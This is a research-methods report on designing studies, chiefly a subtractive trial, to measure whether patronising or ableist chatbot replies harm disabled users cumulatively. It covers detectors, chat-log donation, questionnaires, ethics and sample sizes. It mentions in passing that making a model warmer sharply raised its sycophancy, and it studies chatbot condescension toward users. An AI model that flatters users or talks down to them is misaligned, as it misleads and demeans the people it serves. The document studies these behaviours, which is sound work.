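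Measuring the detector's error rates on one chatbot and applying them to another is also risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this can reverse the result of a comparison between two models. Suppose a warm chatbot slights users in 0.5% of replies and a terse one in 1%. The detector wrongly flags 8% of the warm chatbot's harmless replies, because it misclassifies kindness as pity, but only 5% of the terse one's. With the terse chatbot's error rates, the formula puts the warm chatbot's rate at 4.5%, so the warm chatbot appears much worse than the terse one. A trial that compares two versions of a chatbot therefore needs human-checked samples from both.

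Even a correct overall rate doesn't show which users received the slights. Someone who gets 600 replies in a month, six of them slights, would have about 35 flagged replies, and only five of those would be slights. Comparing users by their flags would mostly mean comparing false alarms. If the detector mistakes comfort for condescension, unhappy users will have more false alarms, since chatbots comfort them more often. Distress would then raise the measured number of slights, the bias that the log was supposed to avoid. To count slights for each user, people have to read the flagged replies, which is manageable at 35 per user each month.

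### Getting hold of the conversations

Companies hold the chat logs, but users can often download their own and donate them to researchers. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), participants used their right of access under European data protection law to get files that included ChatGPT's replies, the time of each message and the model used. Researchers could use the times to match a reply to a mood report made an hour later, and the model names to check whether slights became rarer after an update. These collections can be large. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) draws on the complete histories of 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

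However, most people don't donate their chat histories. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users and offered them $20 for their chat histories, five times the payment for the survey. Only 237 (21%) contributed any. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 ChatGPT users (27%) completed the study and donated their histories.

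Reluctance is only part of the reason people don't donate their data. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 900 German Facebook users in which about 80% were willing to donate data, but only a third of those managed to do it. The Character.AI users had to install a browser extension and download files. Steps like these could exclude some disabled people, such as those who can't easily use a mouse, from a study about them.

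Character.AI users could also choose which chats to share. Someone might hold back a humiliating conversation, or share only the ones in which the chatbot behaved badly. Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman model, which estimates how likely each person was to donate and adjusts the results accordingly. But no such model can show what was in the chats people withheld. Asking for complete histories is better, although these will lack any conversations the user has deleted.

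Some donated chats are unusable. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) kept 145 of 553 donated conversations with companion chatbots, excluding very short ones and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity. A study of slights would need a similar filter, because insults from a villain the user invented are part of the role-play.

Privacy is a harder problem. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million user messages to ChatGPT. Even after they removed the messages in which users described themselves, a language model could infer users' countries and genders from the rest, with F1 scores of 0.86 and 0.76. A model may be able to guess a disability in the same way. Chat histories also contain details about relatives and colleagues who never agreed to take part.

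Some projects protect donors by collecting only the times and lengths of messages, but Zhao and colleagues point out that this doesn't work when a study depends on what the messages mean. Even removing mentions of disability would spoil a study of slights, since "Because you use a wheelchair, I'll keep this simple" is ableist only because it gives the wheelchair as the reason. Researchers need the full text, and should keep it on secure servers and publish only totals and paraphrased examples.

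### Measuring mood, self-esteem, belonging and distress

Researchers should measure the effects of slights with questionnaires, not from the conversations. If coders used the same exchange to judge both whether a chatbot's reply was a slight and whether it upset the user, an angry response from the user could lead them to record both. The measured link between slights and distress would then come partly from the coding.

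Researchers can usefully repeat a question more often when it covers a shorter period. People can report how they feel right now several times a day, but asking them every morning about the past 30 days would mostly cover the same days again.

| Outcome | Suitable measures | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary mood | Short Mood Scale (6 items) | Several times a day |
| State self-esteem | A single question; State Self-Esteem Scale (20 items) | Single question several times a day; full scale weekly |
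| Belonging | A single question; General Belongingness Scale (12 items) | Single question daily; full scale monthly |
| Distress | Kessler K6 (6 items) | Monthly |

The Short Mood Scale asks people to rate themselves between pairs of words such as "unwell" and "well". *Momentary Affective States Are Associated with Momentary Volume, Prospective Trends, and Fluctuation* reports a within-person reliability of 0.70 to 0.77, which is roughly the share of the changes in a person's answers that is real rather than noise. The scale has no item on irritation, the most common complaint about patronising chatbots. *Social Mismatch and Affective Wellbeing* describes a set of eight items whose four negative ones, including "irritated" and "down", had a reliability of 0.68. Rohde, Homan and colleagues (2026) note in *Psychometric Evaluation of Ecological Momentary Assessment Items for Mood* that validated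 questionnaires for repeated smartphone surveys are scarce, so researchers have few alternatives.

State self-esteem is how people feel about themselves at a given moment. *Trait emotion regulation predicts momentary self-esteem level and variability* measured it with one question: "All things considered, how content are you with yourself right now?" A week of answers distinguished one person's average from another's with a reliability of 0.96, but this doesn't show that the question can detect a small drop after a single chatbot reply.

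The State Self-Esteem Scale is longer but more specific. *The Impact of Failures and Successes on Affect and Self-Esteem* used its seven statements about performance, such as "I feel confident about my abilities", before and after people succeeded or failed at something. These statements are well suited to measuring the effects of condescension, because a patronising reply casts doubt on the user's abilities.

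Measures of belonging need more adaptation. The students in *College students' sense of belonging and alcohol use amidst COVID-19* reported every day for 21 days how often they had thought "Maybe I don't belong here". "Here" was their college, and a chatbot user has no equivalent place. Researchers would have to decide whether to ask about the user's workplace, circle of friends or society in general. The General Belongingness Scale avoids this choice with broader statements such as "I feel like an outsider", but its wording suits slow changes better than daily ones.

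Researchers could measure how quickly people recover from a single slight by borrowing a method from studies of exclusion. In *Chronic Childhood Peer Rejection is Associated with Heightened Neural Responses*, adolescents answered questions about belonging, self-esteem and mood immediately after other players left them out of a game, and again about 30 minutes later. Researchers could ask chatbot users the same questions after a slight, and again the next morning to estimate how much of the effect remains.

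The K6 measures how often people have felt nervous, hopeless or worthless, among other things, in the past 30 days. That period is too long for measuring carry-over, but the K6 can show whether small daily effects have turned into lasting distress.

Asking people about slights can also make them perceive more slights. Someone who has to say five times a day whether a chatbot talked down to them will probably start looking for condescension. Researchers should ask about mood first, and should limit questions about slights to once a day, in the evening, or to a random selection of days.

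### Why existing microaggression scales need rewriting

Psychologists designed the current scales to measure slights from people. The Ableist Microaggressions Scale also covers the respondent's whole lifetime, so its scores can hardly change during a month-long study.

A chatbot version of the scale would need different items, not just "the chatbot" in place of "people," because a chatbot can't stare at someone or talk to their companion instead. It would also need to cover slights that the current scale leaves out, such as bringing up a disability stored in the chatbot's memory when the user has asked about something else. A new item might read, "Today the chatbot explained something I had already shown that I knew."

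Changing the period a questionnaire asks about also means changing its wording. For *The Self-esteem Stability Scale (SESS) for Cross-Sectional Direct Assessment of Self-esteem Stability*, researchers adapted a general self-esteem questionnaire to ask about the present moment, and had to remove "at times" from the statement "I certainly feel useless at times".

After changes like these, the evidence that the original scale works no longer applies. *Development and Validation of the Ableist Microaggressions Scale* describes how the scale's developers consulted experts, interviewed people about how they understood the questions and ran a pilot. A chatbot version would need the same steps with disabled chatbot users, followed by a new factor analysis.

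A scale for chatbot slights would also have to work for people with different disabilities. *Measurement Invariance of the Ableist Microaggression Scale Among Adults with Psychiatric Disabilities* (2026) addresses this for the existing scale. Measurement invariance means that people with the same experiences get the same score whichever group they belong to. Without it, autistic users might score higher than blind users only because the questions describe autistic people's experiences better. The newer scale in *Measuring the Impact of Ableism* (2026) is intended for people with visible or invisible disabilities, so it may be a better model for a study that includes both.

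A questionnaire about chatbots would have an advantage over all of these, because researchers could check the answers against the chat logs. If a user reported four slights on Tuesday, coders could read the chatbot's replies from that day. Scores on a good questionnaire would match the logged slights about equally well on users' good and bad days. If scores rose whenever users felt low, even though the replies had not changed, the questionnaire would be measuring users' mood rather than their exposure to slights.

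## Which study designs could detect a cumulative effect without harming participants?

The most promising design is a subtractive trial, which removes slights from one group's chatbot and leaves the other group's unchanged. It can detect a cumulative effect because the two groups receive different numbers of slights for weeks. It also avoids adding harm, since nobody receives more slights than they would have without the study. Its main weakness is that it measures whether people recover when slights stop, which isn't quite the same as whether slights harm them as they accumulate.

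### Five designs compared

| Design | What it can show | Main bias | Ethical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diary study joined to chat logs | Whether people feel worse after days with more logged slights | A user's mood or health affects what they write, and so how the chatbot replies | Loss of privacy, and researchers see slights without acting |
| Trial that adds mild slights | The effect of a known number of extra slights over weeks | People may leave the slighted group | Researchers cause the harm they are looking for |
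| Subtractive trial | The effect of weeks with fewer slights | Rewriting may change more than the condescension | One group keeps receiving its usual slights |
| Trial that randomises individual replies | The immediate effect of one slight | Misses most of any build-up | Low, if the trial only removes slights |
| Before-and-after study of a model update | Whether users' wellbeing changes when the chatbot's tone does | Other things change at the same time | Low, though users whose posts researchers analyse may not know about it |

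The diary study would be the easiest to start. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) linked Character.AI users' survey answers to 464,687 messages from chat histories they were paid to donate, and the same method would work with daily questions about mood. But as with other diary studies, it would be hard to separate the effect of slights from that of a bad day, which can both lower a user's mood and prompt more patronising replies.

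A trial that adds slights avoids this problem because it randomly chooses who receives them. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) is a precedent from social media. It reports two experiments with 1,256 users of X, who installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds for a week. In one experiment, the extension added about 11 hostile political posts a day, and people became angrier (by 5.1 points out of 100) and sadder (by 4.4). In the other, it moved such posts far down the feed, and people became less angry (by 5.1 points) and less sad (by 3.7).

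So removing hostile posts revealed about as large an effect as adding them, without making anyone angrier. The comparison isn't exact, because the extension moved many more posts than it added. Still, the result suggests that researchers may be able to measure the effects of slights without adding any.

US rules are also a reason not to add slights. They exempt some low-risk experiments from the usual requirements, but the procedure must be brief and harmless, and researchers must have no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing (Oregon State University, *benign behavioral interventions*). According to SACHRP's *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), from a committee that advises the US government, the exemption is for research where a review would add little protection.

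Weeks of added condescension wouldn't qualify. A subtractive trial lasting two months isn't brief either, so it would also need a proper review. But its researchers could truthfully tell the reviewers that they weren't adding any slights. The eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, so a company that pays for its own trial may not have to follow these rules.

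Researchers can study the effects of a model update without running an experiment. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) examined posts in a Reddit community for people with AI partners before and after OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Its statistical model distinguished a sudden jump on that date from a change in the trend afterwards. For slights, the trend matters more, since accumulated distress should fade gradually once a chatbot stops being patronising. The March 2026 change in ChatGPT's tone might allow such a test, but the update also changed the accuracy of its answers.

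A comparison group helps rule out the influence of events that affect everyone, such as an election. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared 3,451 Replika users on Reddit with people who posted about other chatbots, posted about voice assistants or did not post about AI. They examined posts from the year before and the year after each person first posted in a Replika community, then subtracted the comparison group's change from the Replika users' change. Language about loneliness and depression increased more among Replika users than in the comparison group.

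However, people may take up Replika because they are becoming lonelier, and the researchers inferred loneliness from posts instead of asking about it. Studying a model update avoids the first problem because users don't choose its date. A company could also give a new, more respectful version to a random half of its users eight weeks before the rest. This would be a subtractive trial if the two versions differed only in how condescending they were.

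### Why randomising single replies isn't enough

In a micro-randomised trial, software decides at random, often hundreds of times per person, whether to do something such as send a reminder to exercise. A version for chatbots would find each patronising reply and, with equal probability, either remove the condescension or show the reply unchanged. Researchers would then compare people's moods after the two kinds of reply.

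This is a good way to measure the immediate effect of a slight, but everyone in the trial receives about half their usual number of slights. Ruth, the deaf user, has a chatbot that patronises her once a day. As in the earlier illustration, each slight adds 0.05 standard deviations of distress, and 90% of her distress carries over to the next day. With half her slights removed at random, her distress levels off at an average of 0.25 standard deviations.

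On days when she receives a slight, it averages 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.05, or 0.275, and on other days it averages 0.9 × 0.25, or 0.225. The difference of 0.05 is only the immediate effect, because the 0.225 left over from earlier days is the same in both cases. If researchers instead gave some people all their slights for weeks and other people none, the two groups would end up 0.50 apart, ten times as much.

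The usual statistical method has this limit by definition. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) explains that it estimates what happens when the software acts or doesn't act at one moment, given the mix of treatments the trial has already delivered.

*Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (Qian, 2025) presents a newer method for estimating how a single treatment affects an outcome at the end of a trial. It could be used to estimate how one slight in the second week affects wellbeing in the eighth. But the trial would still assign all the other slights at random, so the method doesn't compare eight weeks of slights with eight weeks without them.

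In the simple model of carry-over, researchers could get round this by adding up the effects of one slight on each later day. For Ruth, 0.05 + 0.045 + 0.0405 and so on comes to 0.50. The sum is right only if a slight hurts the same amount however many others she has received, so it assumes no sensitisation or habituation. In a case Qian describes, treatments weaken one another when they come close together, so the estimated effect of each one depends on how often the trial delivers them.

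Real effects may not follow a simple model in which each one fades with time. Qian reanalysed HeartSteps, a trial of prompts to be active, and found that early prompts affected the final outcome more than later ones did. Under the simple model, the later prompts should have mattered more. Early slights might also matter more than their age would suggest, for instance if they settle what a user thinks of the chatbot.

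### When vignettes are enough

Researchers can study some questions about slights without insulting participants by asking them to judge short written scenes, called vignettes. For a study of AI coaching, Taheri and colleagues wrote 40 vignettes involving disabled characters. Half contained an ableist microaggression based on Conover's four domains, and half showed a similar encounter without one. Participants rated how they thought the disabled character would feel, from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). Before any coaching, the ableist vignettes averaged 3.40 and the neutral ones 6.18.

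Participants then either read about microaggressions or talked to a disabled character played by an AI. Some of those who talked to the character also received private suggestions from an AI coach, which were ableist for one group and inclusive for another. After ableist coaching, people rated new ableist scenes 0.74 points lower than they had rated the earlier ones, compared with 0.28 points lower after inclusive coaching. Many had rejected the ableist advice, and doing so may have made them think harder about what was wrong with it.

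Vignettes are enough to find out whether people recognise a slight, or which of two wordings they find worse. They would be a good way to decide which phrases a trial should remove. For example, researchers could show disabled readers five versions of a warning about travelling alone and ask which ones offend them, without directing any of the warnings at a reader who is planning a trip.

These results can't show whether slights accumulate. Participants judged a character's feelings, not their own, and someone who correctly predicts that a remark will annoy a blind character may have no idea how the character will feel after hearing it every day for two months. Only 12 of the 160 people in the analysis said they were disabled. The coaching took place in a single session, so the study also can't show how long its effects lasted.

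### A subtractive trial, step by step

The trial would recruit disabled and non-disabled adults who use a chatbot most days and already receive slights from it. Including both groups would show whether removing condescension helps disabled people more or helps everyone equally. Volunteers would share some recent conversations, and the researchers would invite those whose chatbots had patronised them often enough. Piccardi and colleagues used a similar screen, admitting only people whose social media feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened.

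**2. Observe everyone for a week.** Participants install the software and start answering questions, but the software doesn't change any replies yet. This baseline shows how many slights each person normally receives and gives participants time to get used to the questions. The researchers then randomly assign people to two groups with similar numbers of disabled people and of people who receive many slights.

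**3. The software starts rewriting replies.** It now sits between the chatbot and the user. In the treatment group, it removes condescension and keeps the content, while in the control group it makes a small neutral change elsewhere in the reply. In this invented example, a blind user has asked how to descale a coffee machine.

| Version | Reply |
|---|---|
| Original | "Descaling involves very hot water, so ask someone sighted to do it for you. Run the vinegar through twice, then rinse." |
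| Treatment group | "Descaling involves very hot water. Run the vinegar through twice, then rinse." |
| Control group | "Descaling involves very hot water, so ask someone sighted to do it for you. Put the vinegar through twice, then rinse." |

The control version leaves the patronising words unchanged. If the software paraphrased them, it might make them harsher, and the researchers would then be writing slights themselves.

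Software of this kind already exists for social media. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains how a browser extension can intercept what a website sends and edit it before it appears on the page. *Outer Limits* (2026) describes one that replaces posts and comments on Reddit, which participants can stop by uninstalling it.

An extension lets people keep their own chatbot, including its memory of their disability, but it may not work on their phones. On one of the two recruitment sites that Piccardi and colleagues used, 4,293 people began the screening and 1,753 installed the extension and opened X. Most of the others had unsupported devices or browsers. The alternative is a chat window run by the researchers. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes one that connects to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A chat window would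 be easier to control, but participants would lose their chatbot's memory, which may be the source of many slights. For a trial of ordinary use, the extension is the better choice, provided it works with screen readers and other assistive technology.

In one design, participants use their chatbots normally for eight weeks. They answer a few questions about mood every evening and longer ones about self-esteem and belonging every week. Most of the questions are unrelated to chatbots.

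**5. The researchers switch off the rewriting and keep asking questions for four weeks.** Both groups now see their chatbots' original replies. The difference between the groups should shrink gradually if slights accumulate, or disappear within a day if people recover overnight.

The table shows the difference in distress, in standard deviations, that the simple model predicts if the software removes one slight a day and each slight adds 0.05.

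| Time | If people recover overnight | If 90% of distress carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 of rewriting | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Day 7 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Day 28 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Day 56 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 7 days after rewriting stops | 0 | 0.24 |
| 28 days after rewriting stops | 0 | 0.03 |

A cumulative effect would appear as a gap between groups that widens for weeks and then closes slowly. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* reports a widening gap in a trial of the wellbeing app Flourish. The app's users had more positive emotions than the control group, by 0.23 standard deviations after four weeks and 0.33 after six.

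Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on emotions the day after their trial ended, and took this as a sign that the effects were short-lived. But during the trial they had asked people how angry or sad they felt, whereas afterwards they asked how often people had felt each emotion over the past week. A trial of slights should ask the same questions throughout.

The subtractive design could miss lasting harm, and better questions wouldn't fix this. Most participants will have used chatbots for years. If slights have already had a lasting effect, such as making a disabled woman doubt that she can travel alone, eight weeks of respectful replies may not reverse it. The trial would then find little benefit even though the slights had done harm. Recruiting some people who are new to chatbots would help, because slights would have had less time to affect them. If removing slights protected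 the new users but did nothing for the experienced ones, lasting harm would be a likely explanation.

### If the rewriting changes more than condescension

It is hard to change a chatbot's manner without changing anything else. When Kirk and colleagues made Llama 3.1 warmer, its score on tests of sycophancy rose from 36.9% at the coldest setting they tested to 88.6% at the warmest, although they used a narrower range of settings in the trial. Removing condescension could similarly make replies shorter, cooler or less cautious, and any of these changes might affect users' moods.

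Kirk and colleagues ran checks that a trial of slights could copy. Before the main trial, 297 people rated conversations for warmth and coherence, and the researchers tested the altered model's knowledge, reasoning and coding. In a trial of slights, raters could compare original and rewritten replies for warmth, length and usefulness without knowing which was which, and other people could check the facts. If the treatment replies were 10% shorter, the control layer could shorten its replies by the same amount by cutting harmless words.

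Warmth is more difficult, because "How inspiring!" is both warm and condescending. The software could replace it with something friendly that doesn't imply low expectations, such as "Have a great trip." It should keep every safety warning and remove only the suggestion that the user can't handle the risk. If a user in either group seems to be in crisis, the software should leave the replies unchanged.

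Chatbots usually display a reply as they write it, but the software has to read the whole reply before changing it, which causes a delay. The control layer should also cause the same delay as the treatment layer, or the trial will partly measure users' impatience with the delay. The extension used by Piccardi and colleagues added about three seconds in every group when people first opened their feeds.

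### If slights are too rare

At one slight per 100 replies, a person who gets 20 replies a day would receive about 11 slights in eight weeks. If the software removed 80% of them, the groups would differ by about nine slights per person, or one every six days, which is a weak test of whether the effects of slights accumulate. At five slights per 100 replies, the difference would be about 45.

Screening for people who receive many slights helps, but less than it seems to. Someone whose chatbot patronised them six times in the week of chats they shared may have had an unusual week and normally be patronised only twice. The researchers should use the baseline week as a second measurement to predict how far apart the groups will be.

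Researchers should also decide in advance how large a difference in exposure would make the test worthwhile, and check the logs to see whether they achieved it. Piccardi and colleagues reported that their extension cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%. If a trial of slights fell well short of its target, it would have failed to test the question, so a finding of no effect would not show that slights are harmless.

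### If users guess their group

A participant who realises that the software is making the chatbot more respectful may report feeling better because she thinks she should. This is less likely if the changes are subtle. In the study of X, 74.2% of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience, and the others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made.

Participants can discover the rewriting more easily with chatbots because they can reread a conversation on another device. Someone who opens yesterday's chat on a phone without the software will see the original condescending reply. Researchers could ask participants to use one device where possible, and the software should store each rewritten reply so that participants see the same version each time.

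Researchers should ask participants after the first week which group they think they are in, and why. By the eighth week, a correct guess is hard to interpret. A participant may guess that she had the respectful version because she has felt better lately, in which case the treatment led to the guess, rather than the guess making her feel better. For the same reason, the analysis shouldn't exclude everyone who guessed correctly.

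### If the people most hurt leave

Harm can cause people to drop out, which could hide the effect the trial is meant to detect. Suppose each group has 100 people and would average 50 on a wellbeing questionnaire, with a standard deviation of 10, if its chatbots were respectful. In the control group, slights lower the scores of 20 people by 10 points, so the group's average falls to 48, a d of 0.2. But if those 20 people delete the software and ignore the final survey, the other 80 will average 50 and the results won't show the harm.

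The main remedy is to keep questioning people who stop using the chatbot, and to pay them the same for answering. Researchers should then analyse all participants in the groups they were first assigned to. The Flourish trial did this, including all its participants however little they had used the app. In the year-long survey of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues, 108 of the 439 people who returned had stopped using chatbots. The researchers recorded their use as zero and kept them in the analysis, then repeated the analysis without them and reached the same conclusions.

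Piccardi and colleagues excluded people who had loaded their feeds fewer than ten times, and didn't send them the final survey. This may have caused little bias in a study of political posts, where dropout looked similar across the groups. In a trial of chatbot slights, the same rule could exclude the people who left because they felt insulted.

Dropout can bias the result even when equal numbers leave each group. Ten people might leave the control group because the chatbot upset them, while ten leave the treatment group because the software is slow. The researchers should compare the leavers' earlier answers, ask them why they left, and recalculate the result under pessimistic assumptions, for example that people who left the control group were half a standard deviation worse off than those who stayed. They should also treat giving up the chatbot as a separate outcome, because people who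 quit lose a useful tool even if quitting protects their mood.

People who stop using the chatbot no longer receive slights and may recover, so keeping them in the analysis will make the average effect smaller than the effect on people who stay. The trial would measure the effect of giving people a patronising chatbot that they are free to abandon. It would probably underestimate the harm to someone who needs a chatbot to write emails and can't easily give it up.

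### Consent and debriefing

Telling participants the hypothesis could distort the results. In the vignette study, people rated even the neutral encounters 0.20 points lower after reading a seven-page module about microaggressions. Those who instead had an inclusively coached or uncoached conversation rated them 0.15 to 0.20 points higher afterwards. A consent form that explained microaggressions might make both groups see condescension in harmless replies.

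Taheri and colleagues told participants only that the research examined "how people interpret social interactions in everyday scenarios." A subtractive trial has to disclose more, because people act on what chatbots tell them. Participants need to know that software will read their conversations and may reword the chatbot's replies, that it could make mistakes, and who will see the data. The researchers could still withhold which kind of wording they are studying.

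Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* lists the conditions under which an ethics board may approve incomplete consent. The research must involve no more than minimal risk, must not harm participants' rights or welfare, and must be impracticable with full consent. Participants should get a full explanation afterwards whenever possible. The university also encourages researchers to consider telling participants beforehand that the study withholds some information. A subtractive trial could plausibly meet these conditions, since the control group receives only the slights it would have received anyway. A trial that adds slights for weeks would have difficulty meeting them, because its researchers suspect that the added slights do harm.

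At the end of the study, the researchers should explain its purpose, let participants withdraw their data, and show them how to ask a chatbot for a different tone. Participants should also be able to choose whether to see their own results, because someone who never noticed any condescension may not want to learn how often the chatbot patronised them.

### Watching harm without stopping it

For eight weeks, the researchers will be able to see the slights the control group receives and could remove them with software they have already built. They would usually justify leaving the slights in by saying that nobody yet knows whether removing them helps. That is reasonable for a first trial, but it would be a weaker justification for a repeat if the first trial found clear harm. The diary study has the same problem, and its participants have no chance of getting a more respectful chatbot.

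Researchers who monitor people at risk of suicide face a much more serious version of this dilemma and have resolved it in different ways. In *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, a score above 4 on a scale from 0 to 6 triggered an automatic alert, and researchers contacted the participant within 15 minutes. The protocol for *SIMON*, a four-week study of suicidal thoughts, draws on the guidelines in *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies* (Nock, Kleiman and colleagues, 2020) but rejects their suggestion to respond to risk in real time. This is partly because experts don't agree on how to judge a person's current risk, and partly because phones sent in their data only when they had Wi-Fi. Instead, the researchers repeatedly give participants information about helplines and tell them beforehand whether their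 answers will prompt any action.

*Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research* suggests that researchers studying self-injury can contact participants who report a strong intention to die without undermining the study. But contacting participants every time they report self-injury would defeat the study's purpose and might discourage them from reporting it. In a trial of slights, researchers could likewise record a patronising reply without acting on it, but contact a participant who reports severe distress and block abusive or dangerous replies in either group.

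Researchers would have to use the same thresholds for offering help in both groups and record every contact. If slights cause distress, more people in the control group will need help, and that help will make the groups look more alike.

Participants also need a way to stop. Kirk and colleagues gave theirs a button that ended a conversation and alerted the researchers, though people used it only for technical problems. An independent committee could also compare the groups halfway through the trial. If the control group was worse off by a margin set in advance, the committee could end the comparison and give everyone the respectful version. The researchers could still learn something about accumulation by measuring how quickly the control group caught up.

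Disabled people should help to set that margin, since they would bear the harm. Taheri and colleagues had three people with experience of disability review every vignette for clarity, realism and sensitivity. A trial needs to involve disabled people earlier and give them more authority, as paid team members who can reject a rewriting rule or the control condition. An autistic adviser might point out that a blunt answer the software keeps softening was already respectful, and a blind adviser could check whether the extension works with a screen reader.

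## How many people, for how long, and with what analysis?

Allowing for dropout, a subtractive trial would need about 290 people in each group to detect a small effect (d = 0.20) and about 1,140 to detect one half that size. Eight weeks is long enough unless distress fades extremely slowly. Comparing the two groups would show whether slights do harm. To find out whether the harm accumulates, researchers also need to measure how the difference between the groups changes from week to week.

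### What the trial should estimate

The main result should be the difference in average distress during week eight between everyone assigned to rewritten replies and everyone assigned to their chatbot's usual replies. Dividing this difference by the standard deviation gives the effect size, d. Researchers could also compare belonging this way, but testing several outcomes makes a false positive more likely, so they should name one main outcome in advance. If they want two main outcomes, they can split the usual 5% error rate between the two tests, which requires about 21% more people. Kirk and colleagues reduced the number of tests by combining 23 questions from four questionnaires into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health.

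The week-eight difference depends on the effect per slight, the number of slights the software removes, and how much distress carries over from day to day. Suppose again that each slight adds 0.05 standard deviations of distress. If the software removes 45 slights per person over eight weeks, or 0.8 a day, the groups end up 0.40 standard deviations apart when 90% of distress carries over to the next day, but only 0.04 apart when none does. If it removes nine slights, the differences are 0.08 and 0.008. Trials could therefore range from an obvious benefit to no detectable one, even with the same effect per slight.

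A company deciding whether to change its chatbot needs to know the difference at week eight. The effect per slight is more useful for predicting how a chatbot that slights people more or less often would affect them.

### How many people

By convention, a trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (its power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. The number of people needed in each group is then:

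n = 15.7 / d²

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people. A d of 0.20 requires 392 people per group, and a d of 0.10 requires 1,570.

Researchers can recruit fewer people if they adjust for how distressed each person was before the trial. People who are distressed in week eight were often distressed in the baseline week too, and removing that predictable part makes any effect of the slights easier to detect. Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, multiply the sample size n by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the earlier and later scores. A correlation of 0.7 gives 0.51, so the trial needs about half as many people.

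The table shows the number of people per group. The last column divides by 0.7, to allow for 30% of participants dropping out.

| Effect (d) | No adjustment | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.7 | To recruit, with a correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 4,710 | 3,200 | 4,580 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 1,180 | 800 | 1,140 |
| 0.20 | 392 | 294 | 200 | 286 |
| 0.40 | 98 | 74 | 50 | 71 |

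A correlation of 0.7 may be optimistic. Walters and colleagues calculated 464 such correlations from 20 clinical trials and found an average of 0.50, with half between 0.41 and 0.60. But the patients in those trials had conditions such as leg ulcers and back pain, so their health might change a lot, and some of the trials lasted two years.

A trial of slights could measure negative emotion more reliably by averaging a week of diaries at the start and another at the end. In the diary study of Mexican-origin adolescents by Valentino and colleagues, stable differences between people accounted for 64% of the variation in daily negative emotion. Scores from two single evenings would then correlate at about 0.64, but two seven-day averages would correlate at about 0.93 if nobody's usual mood changed in between. Some people's usual mood will change over eight weeks, so 0.7 is a reasonable correlation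 to plan for. A cautious team would assume 0.5 and recruit about 420 people per group to detect an effect of 0.20.

These assumptions can greatly change how many people a trial plans to recruit. Walters and colleagues describe a trial of shoulder exercises that first planned for 182 participants. A pilot study of 24 people then suggested that scores varied less than expected and that the correlation would be 0.5, so the team cut the target to 68. The correlations in the finished trial averaged 0.44, close to the plan, but a pilot of 24 people was too small to justify such a large cut.

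Dropout is just as hard to predict. Kirk and colleagues lost only 9% of the people who started their four-week trial, whereas the four-week ChatGPT experiment enrolled 2,539 people and ended with 981. Recruiting extra people can keep the sample large enough, but it doesn't correct the bias if the people hurt most by the slights are the ones who leave.

Researchers would also have to approach far more people than they enrol, because volunteers must share recent conversations before they can join. When Zhang and colleagues asked Character.AI users for their chat histories, 21% shared any. At that rate, researchers would need to approach about 11,000 people to find 2,280 participants, and more after excluding those whose chatbots rarely patronise them.

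Testing whether slights hurt disabled people more than others requires an even larger trial. If half the participants are disabled, detecting a difference of 0.20 between the two effects (say, 0.30 for disabled people and 0.10 for everyone else) requires four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of 0.20, or about 1,140 recruits per group instead of 286.

### What a null result can rule out

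The same formula shows how little some null results mean. The four-week ChatGPT experiment divided its 981 participants among nine conditions, or 109 in each. Rearranging the formula gives the smallest effect that a comparison of two conditions had an 80% chance of detecting:

d = √(15.7 / 109) = 0.38

That is nearly twice the size of a small effect. The experiment would have had a 31% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.20 between two conditions, and an 11% chance of detecting one of 0.10. Even an estimate of exactly zero would have had a 95% confidence interval from −0.27 to 0.27, so it could not have ruled out a small effect in either direction.

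This is the least favourable way to describe the experiment. Adjusting for starting scores, with a correlation of 0.7, would lower the detectable effect from 0.38 to 0.27. Comparing everyone who typed with everyone who used one of the voices would put about 327 people in each group and lower it to 0.22 before adjustment. None of these comparisons concerned slights, but a trial that divided the same number of people among nine kinds of condescension would have the same weakness, and would do much better with two groups.

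### Why eight weeks

In the simple model, if 90% of distress carries over each day, the difference between the groups reaches over 99% of its ceiling within eight weeks. With a carry-over of 97% it reaches 82%, and with 99% only 43%. At 99%, an eight-week trial would underestimate the eventual harm but would almost certainly still detect it, because with 0.8 slights a day, each adding 0.05 standard deviations of distress, the groups would already be 1.7 standard deviations apart. A longer trial would mainly help to detect harm that starts late, and more participants would drop out.

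The difference in week eight can't show accumulation by itself, because many slights that each hurt for an hour could produce the same result. Researchers also need to test whether the difference grows. With 0.8 slights a day and a carry-over of 90%, it would average 0.13 in week one and 0.40 in week eight.

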